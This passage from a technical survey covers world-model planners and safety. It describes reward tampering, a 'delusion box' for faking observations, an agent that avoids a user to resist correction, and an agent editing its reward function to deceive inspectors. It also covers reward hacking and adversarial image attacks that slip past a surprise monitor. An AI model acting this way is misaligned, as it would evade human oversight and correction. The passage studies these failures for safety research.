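The theorem does not cover a planner that compares a short list of fixed plans. Suppose each push to the right moved the block 2.2 cm instead of the predicted 2 cm. The real costs of plans A, B and C would be 15.8, 1.2 and 4.2, so the model would get all three costs wrong but still rank the plans correctly. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies almost always allows an imperfect substitute that never reverses the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same guarantee fails for transition models,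 but its counterexample consists of three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so no model of that task could be exploited.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a weaker condition. Two models are ε-exploitable if each assigns a higher value to a different policy, by a margin of more than ε. Whether this can happen depends on the model's accuracy and how far ahead the agent plans.

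Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's worst error, measured as the largest gap between the real and predicted probabilities of any set of next states, after any action in any state. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps. The models cannot be ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is no longer than

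H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For example, if a designer tolerates reversals of up to ε = 1, the maximum reward for one step, and the model's worst error is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Planning about ten times as far ahead, to 101 steps, would require a model a hundred times as accurate, with a worst error of 0.01%.

The proof uses a known result called the simulation lemma, which limits how far apart the two models can be about the value of any single policy. With an effective horizon of h, the limit is

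B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

A reversal of more than ε in both directions requires errors on two policies that add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible if B is at most ε. At h = 11 and δ = 1%, B is exactly 1.

No tighter formula is possible in general, because the errors reach the limit in one two-state environment. In most cases they stay below it. In two examples with three states each and an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

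The formula is hard to apply to world models in practice. Nobody can measure the worst error over every state and action, since that includes situations missing from the data. The error measure is also very strict for a model that predicts one definite outcome. If the model is certain that the block will move 2 cm and it moves 2.1 cm, the prediction and the outcome do not overlap. The worst error is then 100%, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps, even if the extra millimetre hardly matters.

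### From training error to planning regret in a JEPA

A bound that used average error would be easier to check, because developers can estimate average error from data. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derive one for planners that aim at a goal image, as LeWorldModel does. They measure planning by its regret, the probability of reaching the goal with the best possible plan minus the probability with the plan the agent chose. For a plan of T actions, they give the bound

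average regret ≤ 2Tc√R

R is the model's training error on the action it predicts worst. The factor c depends on how common the starting and goal observations are in the data, and is large when some starting observations are rare.

When the planner chooses a single action, it picks one that the model scores at least as well as the action that is actually best. If the choice was wrong, the model must have underrated the best action, overrated the chosen one, or both. Regret therefore cannot exceed the sum of these two prediction errors, which gives the factor of 2. For longer plans, the proof replaces the best plan's actions with the chosen ones one at a time and adds up the losses, which gives the factor of T.

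Regret is a difference between two probabilities, so a bound above 1 carries no information. With c = 1 and a plan of 25 actions, the bound falls below 1 only when R is under 0.0004.

Cui and colleagues then ask how R depends on the amount of data and on k, the number of dimensions in the latent state. A small k forces the encoder to discard information about how actions change the world, while a larger k preserves more of it but takes more data to learn. Predicting raw pixels is the extreme case, which discards nothing and needs the most data. This tradeoff supports LeCun's case for latent prediction when the discarded details are irrelevant to the task. The full bound also includes a constant that does not shrink with more data.

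The result also applies only to a JEPA whose safeguard against collapse differs from LeWorldModel's, and the multi-step version assumes that each observation and action lead to exactly one next observation. The published proof of the multi-step version has a weak point where it applies the one-action result at every step. This requires each action to be the model's best choice for reaching the next state, but the planner chose the actions based only on the final state they would lead to.

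Longer plans did fail more often in the same paper's experiments. On a simulated block-pushing task, a standard latent world model's success rate fell from 64% at a horizon of 25 to 25% at 50 and 7% at 75. But regret in this theory concerns only the goal, so a plan that reaches the goal has no regret even if it breaks a glass on the way.

### The delusion box

These results concern how well an agent pursues its objective, assuming the objective is fixed. An agent might also get a high score by interfering with the objective or with the information that goes into it.

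In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) restates their argument. Suppose the reward arrives as part of the observation and is at most 1 per step. With the box, the agent can give itself a reward of 1 every time. Without it, the agent earns an average of r, which is less than 1. If the agent assigns probability p to the box being real, using it is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). With r = 0.8, using the box is worth more once p exceeds about 83%, and the agent can bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

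Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that try to predict their observations. A better world model does not protect any of these agents, because the model correctly predicts that the box will work.

Hibbard's remedy is to compute the utility from the agent's model of the world. He explains it with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs themselves. A faked video of happy dogs would do nothing for them. Formally, the agent learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations, and computes

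u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z stands for a possible history of the model's internal states, and the utility u_q depends on those states.

In one of his examples, the agent can observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the world, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the box, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. The agent does not use the box because false observations would hide the variable's value without changing it.

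Hibbard also proves that such an agent won't rewrite its own utility function, assuming that it makes only changes that are strict improvements under its present function and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. But his only demonstrations that the agent resists the box are two small examples. An agent in a perfectly predictable world could stop observing without losing anything. The designers also have to describe what they care about in a way that matches something in the learned model, so ontological crises are a problem for this approach too. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that even some utility functions defined on the state of the world directly favour self-delusion.

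A JEPA planner's objective has the weakness Hibbard was trying to remove, though it may look like his because it scores latent states. LeWorldModel's latent states encode camera frames, so holding a photograph of the finished task in front of the camera would bring the planner's cost close to zero. A more capable model of the same design could predict this, and a planner using it could choose to hold up the photograph.

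### Judging the future by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function itself, for instance by editing its code or manipulating the people who update it, or it can feed the reward function false information, as with the delusion box.

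Researchers use causal diagrams to analyse what an agent has an incentive to influence. An agent has an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. If there is no such chain, the incentive is absent however capable the agent becomes. The diagrams cannot prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

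The main remedy for changes to the reward function, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for an agent choosing an action at time k to value every future state with its present reward function, R_k. A standard reinforcement learner instead values each future state S_t with R_t, the reward function it will have at that time. Under Schmidhuber's approach, the agent gains nothing by replacing R_k with something easier to satisfy, because it still uses R_k to evaluate the states that would follow.

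Everitt and colleagues illustrate the designs with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward settings wrongly favour rocks. Walking past the user corrects the settings, but the agent can also change them itself by standing on a certain square.

| Design | What the best such agent does | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
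| Standard reinforcement learner | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both | It tampers |
| Uses its present reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | It resists correction |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores later changes | Gets corrected and gathers diamonds | It does not protect its reward function from accidents |
| Treats the user's input as evidence about the intended reward | Goes to the user at once and gathers diamonds | It may press the user for information, or dismiss a valid correction |

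The agent that avoids the user does so because it predicts that it would stop gathering rocks if corrected. The other agent accepts correction because it plans as if it would keep its present aim for the whole plan, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change to that aim.

Model-predictive control resembles this second kind of agent. It scores the whole predicted path with its present cost function and assumes that it will carry out the plan it is considering. This is an advantage over a system that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. But the result concerns changes to the reward function, and switching a robot off also changes what happens to the block. A good world model would predict that the block stays where it is if the robot is switched off, so a plan that leads to shutdown would score worse. Byrnes's argument about the robot and its battery therefore still applies.

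The proofs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if people or other machines could inspect the reward function, and the agent might then edit it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

To address the problem of false information, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's suggestion of basing the reward on what the agent believes. This removes the incentive to fake observations if the beliefs contain the relevant facts and the reward function reads them correctly. Retraining the world model can break the second condition. One version of the model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and the next might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipated this could have a reason to prevent updates to its world model.

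None of these designs produces a good reward function. An agent that never tampers will still pursue a badly written objective, which was Byrnes's objection to LeCun.

### Competent agents contain a world model

The results so far concern agents with an explicit world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough long tasks must have learned a world model, whatever its design.

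Their agent receives a goal, observes the full state of its environment and chooses actions without randomness. The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. Its chance of success only has to be at least 1 − f times the best possible chance, for every goal of that length. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

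√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

If a transition has a probability of 50% and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 10 percentage points at n = 51 and 1 percentage point at n = 5,001.

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals to estimate the probability of each outcome. Suppose someone wants to know how often the block tips over when the robot pushes it from a certain position. They give the agent a choice of two goals. In both, it pushes the block 100 times from that position. It succeeds at the first if the block tips at most r times, and at the second if the block tips more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. When r is 0 it should choose the second, and as r rises it will eventually switch to the first. A perfect agent switches near the median number of tips, so a switch at around 10 means the chance of tipping is about 10%. An imperfect agent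 switches somewhere nearby. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Such an agent can act optimally by knowing which action is best, without knowing any of the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from its behaviour.

The bound is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, the bound at n = 51 allows an error of about 0.6 percentage points, six times that probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without learning, for example, that a certain push occasionally shatters a glass.

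In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals and so did not satisfy the theorem's conditions. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became competent at longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state. The extension for hidden states is limited because it requires the agent to succeed at goals that refer to the true state, even when the agent could not tell whether it had succeeded. An agent can achieve goals that refer only to its observations perfectly without knowing the underlying world. In the proof, moving at random is the best strategy after the first action, because the goals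 have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

These theorems narrow the contrast between explicit planners and language models. A language-model agent that met the conditions would contain a predictive model of its environment, even though nobody had built one in. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise remarks that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. But an explicit planner's predictions are easier to inspect. Engineers can run LeWorldModel's predictor on its own and compare its output with the next frame. With a language model, they would have to reconstruct the predictions from its choices or find them in its internal activity.

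Richens and colleagues suggest that models recovered from capable agents could help with safety proposals that need an accurate world model, including the one by Dalrymple and colleagues. The recovery method would be hard to use this way at present because it needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for an office or a city. It also shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and an agent can encode a model without using it to plan.

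The method also depends on knowing the agent's goal, because it infers the world model from the agent's policy and goal, the reverse of planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal. The questioner has to assume that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it receives. If the agent chose its answers to serve another aim, the recovered probabilities could be wrong.

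## Experiments on planners that exploit errors in the model

The theorem about exploitable models predicts that a learned model will rank some plans wrongly, and researchers can test in a simulator whether planners find these errors. They let a planner search with a learned model, carry out the plan it returns, and compare the result with the model's prediction. In 2026 several groups did this with published latent world models. Some of the planners regularly returned plans that worked only in the model, while others almost never did.

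### When a longer search gives a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, start from a known weakness of image classifiers. If a computer adjusts an image until a classifier is certain it shows a cat, the result may be a mosaic of coloured blocks. A planner similarly adjusts a list of actions until the world model predicts that they will reach the goal. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts success but the plan fails in the simulator.

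Tian and colleagues' most detailed test used DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained image encoder extracts from each frame. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door into the next room. The planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM), with 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they carried out the planner's current plan on 148 problems. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, success was 28%.

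The experiments compare planners by their adversarial rate, which is the share of problems solved after at least one round that the planner's final plan fails. On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. MPPI is a planner that averages sampled plans, giving more weight to those that score better. The table gives the rate for all thirteen combinations tested, and its last column shows the effect of a repair called the round-trip check.

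| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher (robot arm) | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube (moving a cube) | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
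| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T (pushing a block) | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The adversarial rate somewhat overstates exploitation, because a problem whose plan is close to the threshold for success can count as solved in one round and lost in the next. On Cube, CEM lost 25 problems, but its final success rate was only 4 percentage points below its best. The 17-point drop on Wall is too large to explain this way.

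*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) claims that a powerful learning algorithm will "inevitably" exploit even tiny inaccuracies in its simulator. The lower half of the table is evidence against this as a general rule for planners, at least with this much search. DINO-WM's predictions on Push-T are imperfect, yet CEM lost none of the 46 problems it had solved. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows for wrong rankings that no search reaches.

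Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the video frames the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model therefore underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and lowered the adversarial rate to 5%. Before the correction, the model's error on held-out data had looked normal.

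Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped less. It lowered the adversarial rate on Wall to 37%, but the rate on Cube stayed at 16% because most of the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

The model's own output was a poor guide to which plans would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube at separating failing plans from working ones. Measures of how unusual the predicted states looked scored at most 0.63. The search had selected plans whose predicted futures resembled success, so those futures looked realistic whether or not the plans worked. This counts against the simplest version of penalising plans that look unfamiliar, an idea Byrnes thought had some promise.

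### The round-trip check

The repair works backwards from the model's predictions. Each predicted step covers a block of five actions. Tian and colleagues train a small network, on the world model's own training data, to look at two consecutive latent states and estimate the sum of the five actions between them. During planning, the network makes this estimate for each pair of predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if the estimate differs from the sum of the actions in the plan:

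new cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

The mismatch is the squared difference, averaged over the blocks, and λ is its weight.

Suppose a working plan has a predicted cost of 1.0 and a mismatch of 0.1, and a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.4 and a mismatch of 0.9. With λ = 1, the new costs are 1.1 and 1.3, so the planner chooses the working plan. With λ = 0.5, they are 1.05 and 0.85, so it chooses the failing one. The check can work without identifying bad plans with certainty, as long as failing plans have mismatches that are larger by enough to outweigh their lower predicted costs.

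The network estimates the sum of the actions between two states because the states seldom determine the individual actions. "Right, up" and "up, right" take a block to the same place, so penalizing each action separately would also penalize good plans. A version that compared single actions raised success on Wall to 64%, compared with 76% for the version that used sums.

The check adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time and leaves the world model unchanged. It helped most where the adversarial rate was high. It helped little on Reacher, probably because the effects of torques on an arm's joints don't simply add up. It brought no significant gain for the six planners with low rates, and five of them succeeded less often with it. Engineers would therefore want to measure the adversarial rate before using the check. Measuring it requires carrying out every intermediate plan, which is harmless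 in a simulator but might not be on a real robot.

The planner could also exploit the checking network, which is also learned. Tian and colleagues do not test for this directly, but when they doubled the number of rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% on Wall and barely changed on Cube and TwoRoom.

All these figures come from carrying out one plan to the end. With replanning, CEM succeeded on 88% of the Wall problems alone and 89% with the check. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and a second plan can make up for a bad first one. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. A benchmark that reports only the agent's success rate with replanning can hide such planning faults.

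### Failures of search and failures of scoring

A planner can miss its goal without exploiting an error in the model, because it may never have tried a good plan. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate search failures from scoring failures by using the planner's cost function to score a plan they know works. The search was at fault if this plan scores better than everything the planner tried, and the scoring was at fault if the planner had tried something that scored at least as well.

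Each model was tested on 96 episodes of Push-T. Search failures made up 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28. On Metaworld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, DINO-WM failed 67 of 112 tasks, all through scoring failures. Jia and colleagues also found only scoring failures in a simulated kitchen, RoboCasa, with two models trained on real-robot data, but those tasks were easy, since a robot that stood still solved 69 of the 90.

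The Metaworld cost function worked well when Jia and colleagues applied it to what actually happened, separating successes from failures with a score of 0.94 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. When they applied it to the model's predictions, it scored 0.54. The known solutions had a real cost of zero, but the model predicted a typical cost of 0.58 for them, compared with 0.32 for the plans CEM chose.

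More search helps only with failures caused by the search. A search four times as large raised DINO-WM's successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's rose from 27 to 34, a gain that could be due to chance.

To check that these differences were not only due to the tasks, Jia and colleagues kept Push-T fixed and made the model worse by storing its numbers with less precision. Scoring failures made up 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits, and 100% at 3 bits.

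Their theory accounts for this pattern. If a planner picks the best-scoring of N fixed candidates and the prediction errors have a typical size σ, the real cost of its choice exceeds the best available by at most

2σ√(2 ln N)

on average. For the 9,000 candidates in one Push-T search, the limit is 8.5σ. Quadrupling the search raises it only to 9.2σ, but doubling the errors doubles it. The proof assumes that the candidates do not depend on the errors. CEM breaks this assumption because it samples each round near the previous winners, which may be why a longer search did so much damage on Wall.

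Jia and colleagues classify 19 of 25 failures on Wall as search failures. This can be true despite the high adversarial rate there, because a planner can drop a working plan for a failing one that scores better and still never try a third plan that would have scored better than either.

To address scoring failures, Jia and colleagues tried acting without the model. They averaged the 30 recorded demonstrations whose start and end best matched the robot's position and its goal. Averaging solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among demonstrations. Much of the advantage came from knowing where the robot's hand should end up, since averaging solved only 13 tasks without that information.

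### Using the model to judge plans

A model can be good enough to compare existing plans but still be a poor guide for creating new ones. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in AntMaze, a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The paper examines a planner that improves its plans by gradient descent, repeatedly changing the actions to lower the predicted cost.

In searches from 720 situations, the real distance from the goal (measured in the latent space) fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. After 90 steps it was 23.4, so the last 80 steps brought no further improvement. Meanwhile, the gap between the real and predicted distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

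They then gave the same model eight plans at a time and measured how often it ranked the best one first. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The model succeeded 27% of the time with action sequences from the training data, 22% with plans from a network trained to propose them, and only 12% with plans from the long gradient search. That search had driven all eight plans towards the model's errors, so their scores no longer helped identify the best one.

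Liu and colleagues therefore let the proposal network generate plans and used the world model only to choose among them. Over 450 AntMaze episodes, the success rate rose from 67.6% to 78.7%. It reached 89.1% when they added five gradient steps with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, and planning took 26 times less computation than the original search. On Cube and another navigation task, however, a single unscored proposal already solved every problem, so the success there came from the proposal network.

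This method and averaging demonstrations both keep the agent close to recorded behaviour, where the model is most accurate. This makes the agent less likely to find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, the same drawback that Byrnes saw in penalising unfamiliar plans.

Another remedy changes the cost function. In an ordinary JEPA, two states can be close in latent space even though a wall separates them. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder so that latent distance reflects how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. Success rose from 55% to 71% on a version of Wall with small movements, and from 54% to 63% in mazes. The paper did not measure exploitation, so the gains may come entirely from making the planner's search easier.

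These experiments suggest that the search method matters, though less than the model and the task. On Wall, MPPI had a higher adversarial rate than CEM with both models tested, but their rates were about equal on Cube and TwoRoom. Gradient search did badly in AntMaze, but nobody compared it with CEM there. *Dream-MPC* (2026), however, reports that a gradient planner's predicted and actual rewards stayed close on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning, but the evidence is thin, with three training runs and ten episodes each.

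### Policies trained in imagination

*Physical AI* (2026) points out that when a policy learns from imagined rollouts, prediction errors spread into the policy and its critic. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2018. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), their agent learned to put out incoming fireballs in its model of a video game, which is impossible in the real game.

The same failure has since appeared in robotics. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's policy entirely inside a video-generative world model. The task was to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In one imagined rollout, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into it. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

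To correct the errors that these policies exploited, Amigo and colleagues ran the policies on the real robot and retrained the model on recordings of the results. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated demonstrations. None of the real-robot comparisons isolates the effect of the seven rounds. The method also requires people to carry out a faulty plan to correct the model, which is acceptable when the worst outcome is a failed grasp but not when failure would injure someone.

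A different fault appeared when the same group trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a goal. Trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the robot learned to collect small rewards by repeatedly approaching the cube and backing away. This is reward hacking, and a perfectly accurate world model would not have prevented it.

Several groups use video-generative simulators to improve robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a rollout in which the simulator predicts a successful grasp but the real robot misses. The method shortens imagined rollouts by starting some near critical moments, and it updates the simulator with data from the improving policy. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, training on imagined rollouts raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method without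 these precautions reached 50.9%, though it also used a different video model.

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) train another network to estimate how unreliable each imagined clip is, and reduce the clip's reward accordingly. With a penalty weight of 0.3, a clip with an unreliability of 0.5 earns 85% of its usual reward. On a real humanoid robot, the trained policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the original policy and 29 for a version of Jiang and colleagues' method. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

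The simulator's accuracy matters for this kind of training. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), training inside the least accurate of three simulators improved success on one group of LIBERO tasks by 0.8 points, while training in the other two improved it by 13.8 and 33.4 points. Alternating between training the policy and refining the simulator can also help on real robots. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that two such cycles raised success from 13.3% to 50.0% on one real task and from 26.7% to 53.3% on another.

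*WoVR+* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence about simulator accuracy. It reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in a learned simulator and on a real robot, based on two policies for each of three tasks, with 120 runs in each setting. But this was measured before any training in the simulator. Policies start to exploit the simulator's errors when training selects for behavior that benefits from them, so the correlation might not hold afterwards.

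### Manipulation through the inputs

An outsider can also exploit a model's errors by altering its input. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this on LeWorldModel in *Spoofing the Latent State*. They made imperceptible changes to the goal image so that the encoder would place the object somewhere else. Success on Push-T fell from 87% to 32% across 300 episodes, while random noise twice as strong had no effect. In many of the failures, the planner competently pushed the block towards the false goal.

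Success also fell on LeWorldModel's other three tasks, from 86% to 38% on TwoRoom, from 61% to 30% on Reacher, and from 70% to 54% on Cube. The drop was smallest on Cube, partly because the cube was already close enough to the goal at the start of 73% of episodes.

LeWorldModel has two features that might have protected it. The first, a training term that spreads latent states into a Gaussian distribution, gave no protection. It controls the overall distribution but not how far a small change to one image can move its latent state. The second, a "surprise" score, compares the predicted next latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the next camera frame. It detected every case in which a single camera frame was false, and between 44% and 59% of cases in which all the frames were false in a consistent way, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It could not detect a false goal image,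 because the model never predicts the goal.

*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) studied DINO-WM, LeWorldModel, a Dreamer variant and Nvidia's Cosmos 3. Altered images could make all four get the present state wrong, and could also make three of them predict the wrong effects for an action.

Manipulation can also corrupt safety tests that use a world model. The Dreamer variant compared an action sequence suited to the real situation with one suited to a different situation. When the images were altered, it preferred the wrong sequence in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task.

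Rathbun and colleagues prove that defenses should target the encoder, because no predictor can be right about two situations in which an action has different results if the encoder gives both the same latent state. Their experiments support this. Training the predictor on manipulated examples brought little or no benefit and made ordinary planning worse. Training the encoder to give an altered image the same latent state as the original restored nearly all the planning performance of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, and cut the Dreamer variant's wrong preferences to between 7% and 15%. Cosmos 3 recovered only partly, and it was evaluated only at the model level, without controlling a robot. Attempts to corrupt a policy during training were inconclusive.

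Both studies assume an attacker who knows the encoder's weights and can edit the digital images. This is realistic for a published model, but the results are weaker evidence about private models or about attackers who can only change objects in front of the camera. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest other defences, such as smoothing the images or checking the goal image against the first camera frame, but did not test them.

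### From pushing blocks to capable agents

Nearly all the evidence about exploitation comes from simulators, apart from a few dozen real-robot trials per method. Tian et al. and Jia et al. tested plans of at most 30 actions. None of these experiments provides evidence about regular use, such as how often a planner would exploit its model over months.

It is also unclear how the results would change with scale. A more capable agent would probably have a more accurate world model, which reduces exploitation. But it would also search more widely and plan further ahead, which gives model errors more chances to affect the choice of plan. The experiments vary accuracy and search length separately in small systems, so they cannot show which would matter more in a large one.

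None of the planners had a guardrail in its cost function, either. The experiments measure how often a planner wrongly predicts that it will reach its goal. They don't test how often a planner wrongly predicts that a plan will leave a glass intact, which would be more relevant to LeCun's safety claim.

Most of the failures were also failures of competence, in which the agent ended up on the wrong side of a wall or closed its hand on nothing. A more accurate model would have prevented these, but it would not have stopped Byrnes's robot with the morphine drip.

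## Experiments on keeping model-based agents within safety limits

Several research groups have given model-based agents explicit safety limits and counted how often the agents still collide, spill or fall. Their methods include planning within a limit on safety penalties, overriding dangerous actions, avoiding actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, and learning from people's judgments of behaviour simulated by the world model.

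### Planning under a cost limit

Some simulators assign a cost each time an agent hits something and keep this cost separate from the reward. A constrained agent tries to maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit b. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds this constraint to Dreamer by training the world model to predict costs as well as rewards. One version plans at run time with the cross-entropy method, taking some of its candidate plans from a policy trained only on reward. It differs from the standard method in how it ranks plans in each round. If enough plans stay below the limit, the planner discards the others and ranks the safe ones by reward. If too few do, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first.

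Each plan covers only a short part of an episode, so the planner scales the plan's predicted cost up to the full episode. With a 15-step plan and a 1,000-step episode, one predicted collision counts as about 67, so a limit of 2 per episode would rule out that plan.

Under this rule, the agent cannot breach the limit to make more progress towards its goal as long as enough safe plans exist, whereas LeCun's weighted guardrails allow that trade-off. Two other versions of SafeDreamer also use a weighted sum, reward − λ × cost, but they raise λ when costs exceed the limit. One of them trains a policy on imagined rollouts, so the trained agent acts without checking any limit.

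Huang and colleagues tested the method on five camera-based tasks in which simulated robots move around obstacles. The version that trains a policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, and its penalty for safety violations was 94.3% lower. The reward matters because a robot could avoid every collision by standing still.

A comparison planner that used the real simulator instead of a learned model still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, so an accurate model was not enough for safety. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the planner's short horizon and its lack of a critic to estimate later safety violations. They also found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce violations depended heavily on the size of the latent state and on how heavily training weighted image reconstruction. It is unclear how well the same method would work with a JEPA, which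 has no reconstruction term.

Later work applies constrained learning to harder settings. *PIGDreamer* (2025) uses privileged information to guide the world model of an agent that cannot observe the full state, and *SafeDojo* (2026) uses safe reinforcement learning for robots that follow written instructions.

### Filters that override dangerous actions

A safety filter is a separate component that checks the actions of any controller, including a human operator. It has to intervene while the failure can still be prevented. If someone yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, for example, a spill may become unavoidable well before the first sweet lands on the table.

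Control engineers describe this with two functions. The margin ℓ(z) is negative if state z is already a failure. The safety value V(z) is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it does everything it can to stay safe from now on:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state that follows action a. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

Suppose a cart rolls towards a staircase at 3 cm per time step, and braking reduces its speed by 1 cm per step before each move. The cart therefore needs 2 + 1 = 3 cm to stop. If the edge is 5 cm away, the cart can stop with 2 cm to spare, so V = 2. If the edge is 2 cm away, the cart is still on the floor and ℓ = 2, but even with full braking it will go 1 cm past the edge, so V = −1.

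This method, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, traditionally requires equations of motion, and there are no good ones for sweets in a soft bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a world model trained on recordings that include failures. A classifier learns ℓ from images labelled safe or failed. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates V and trains a safety policy that keeps V as high as possible.

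At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the controller's proposed action. If V at that state is above a small positive threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy acts.

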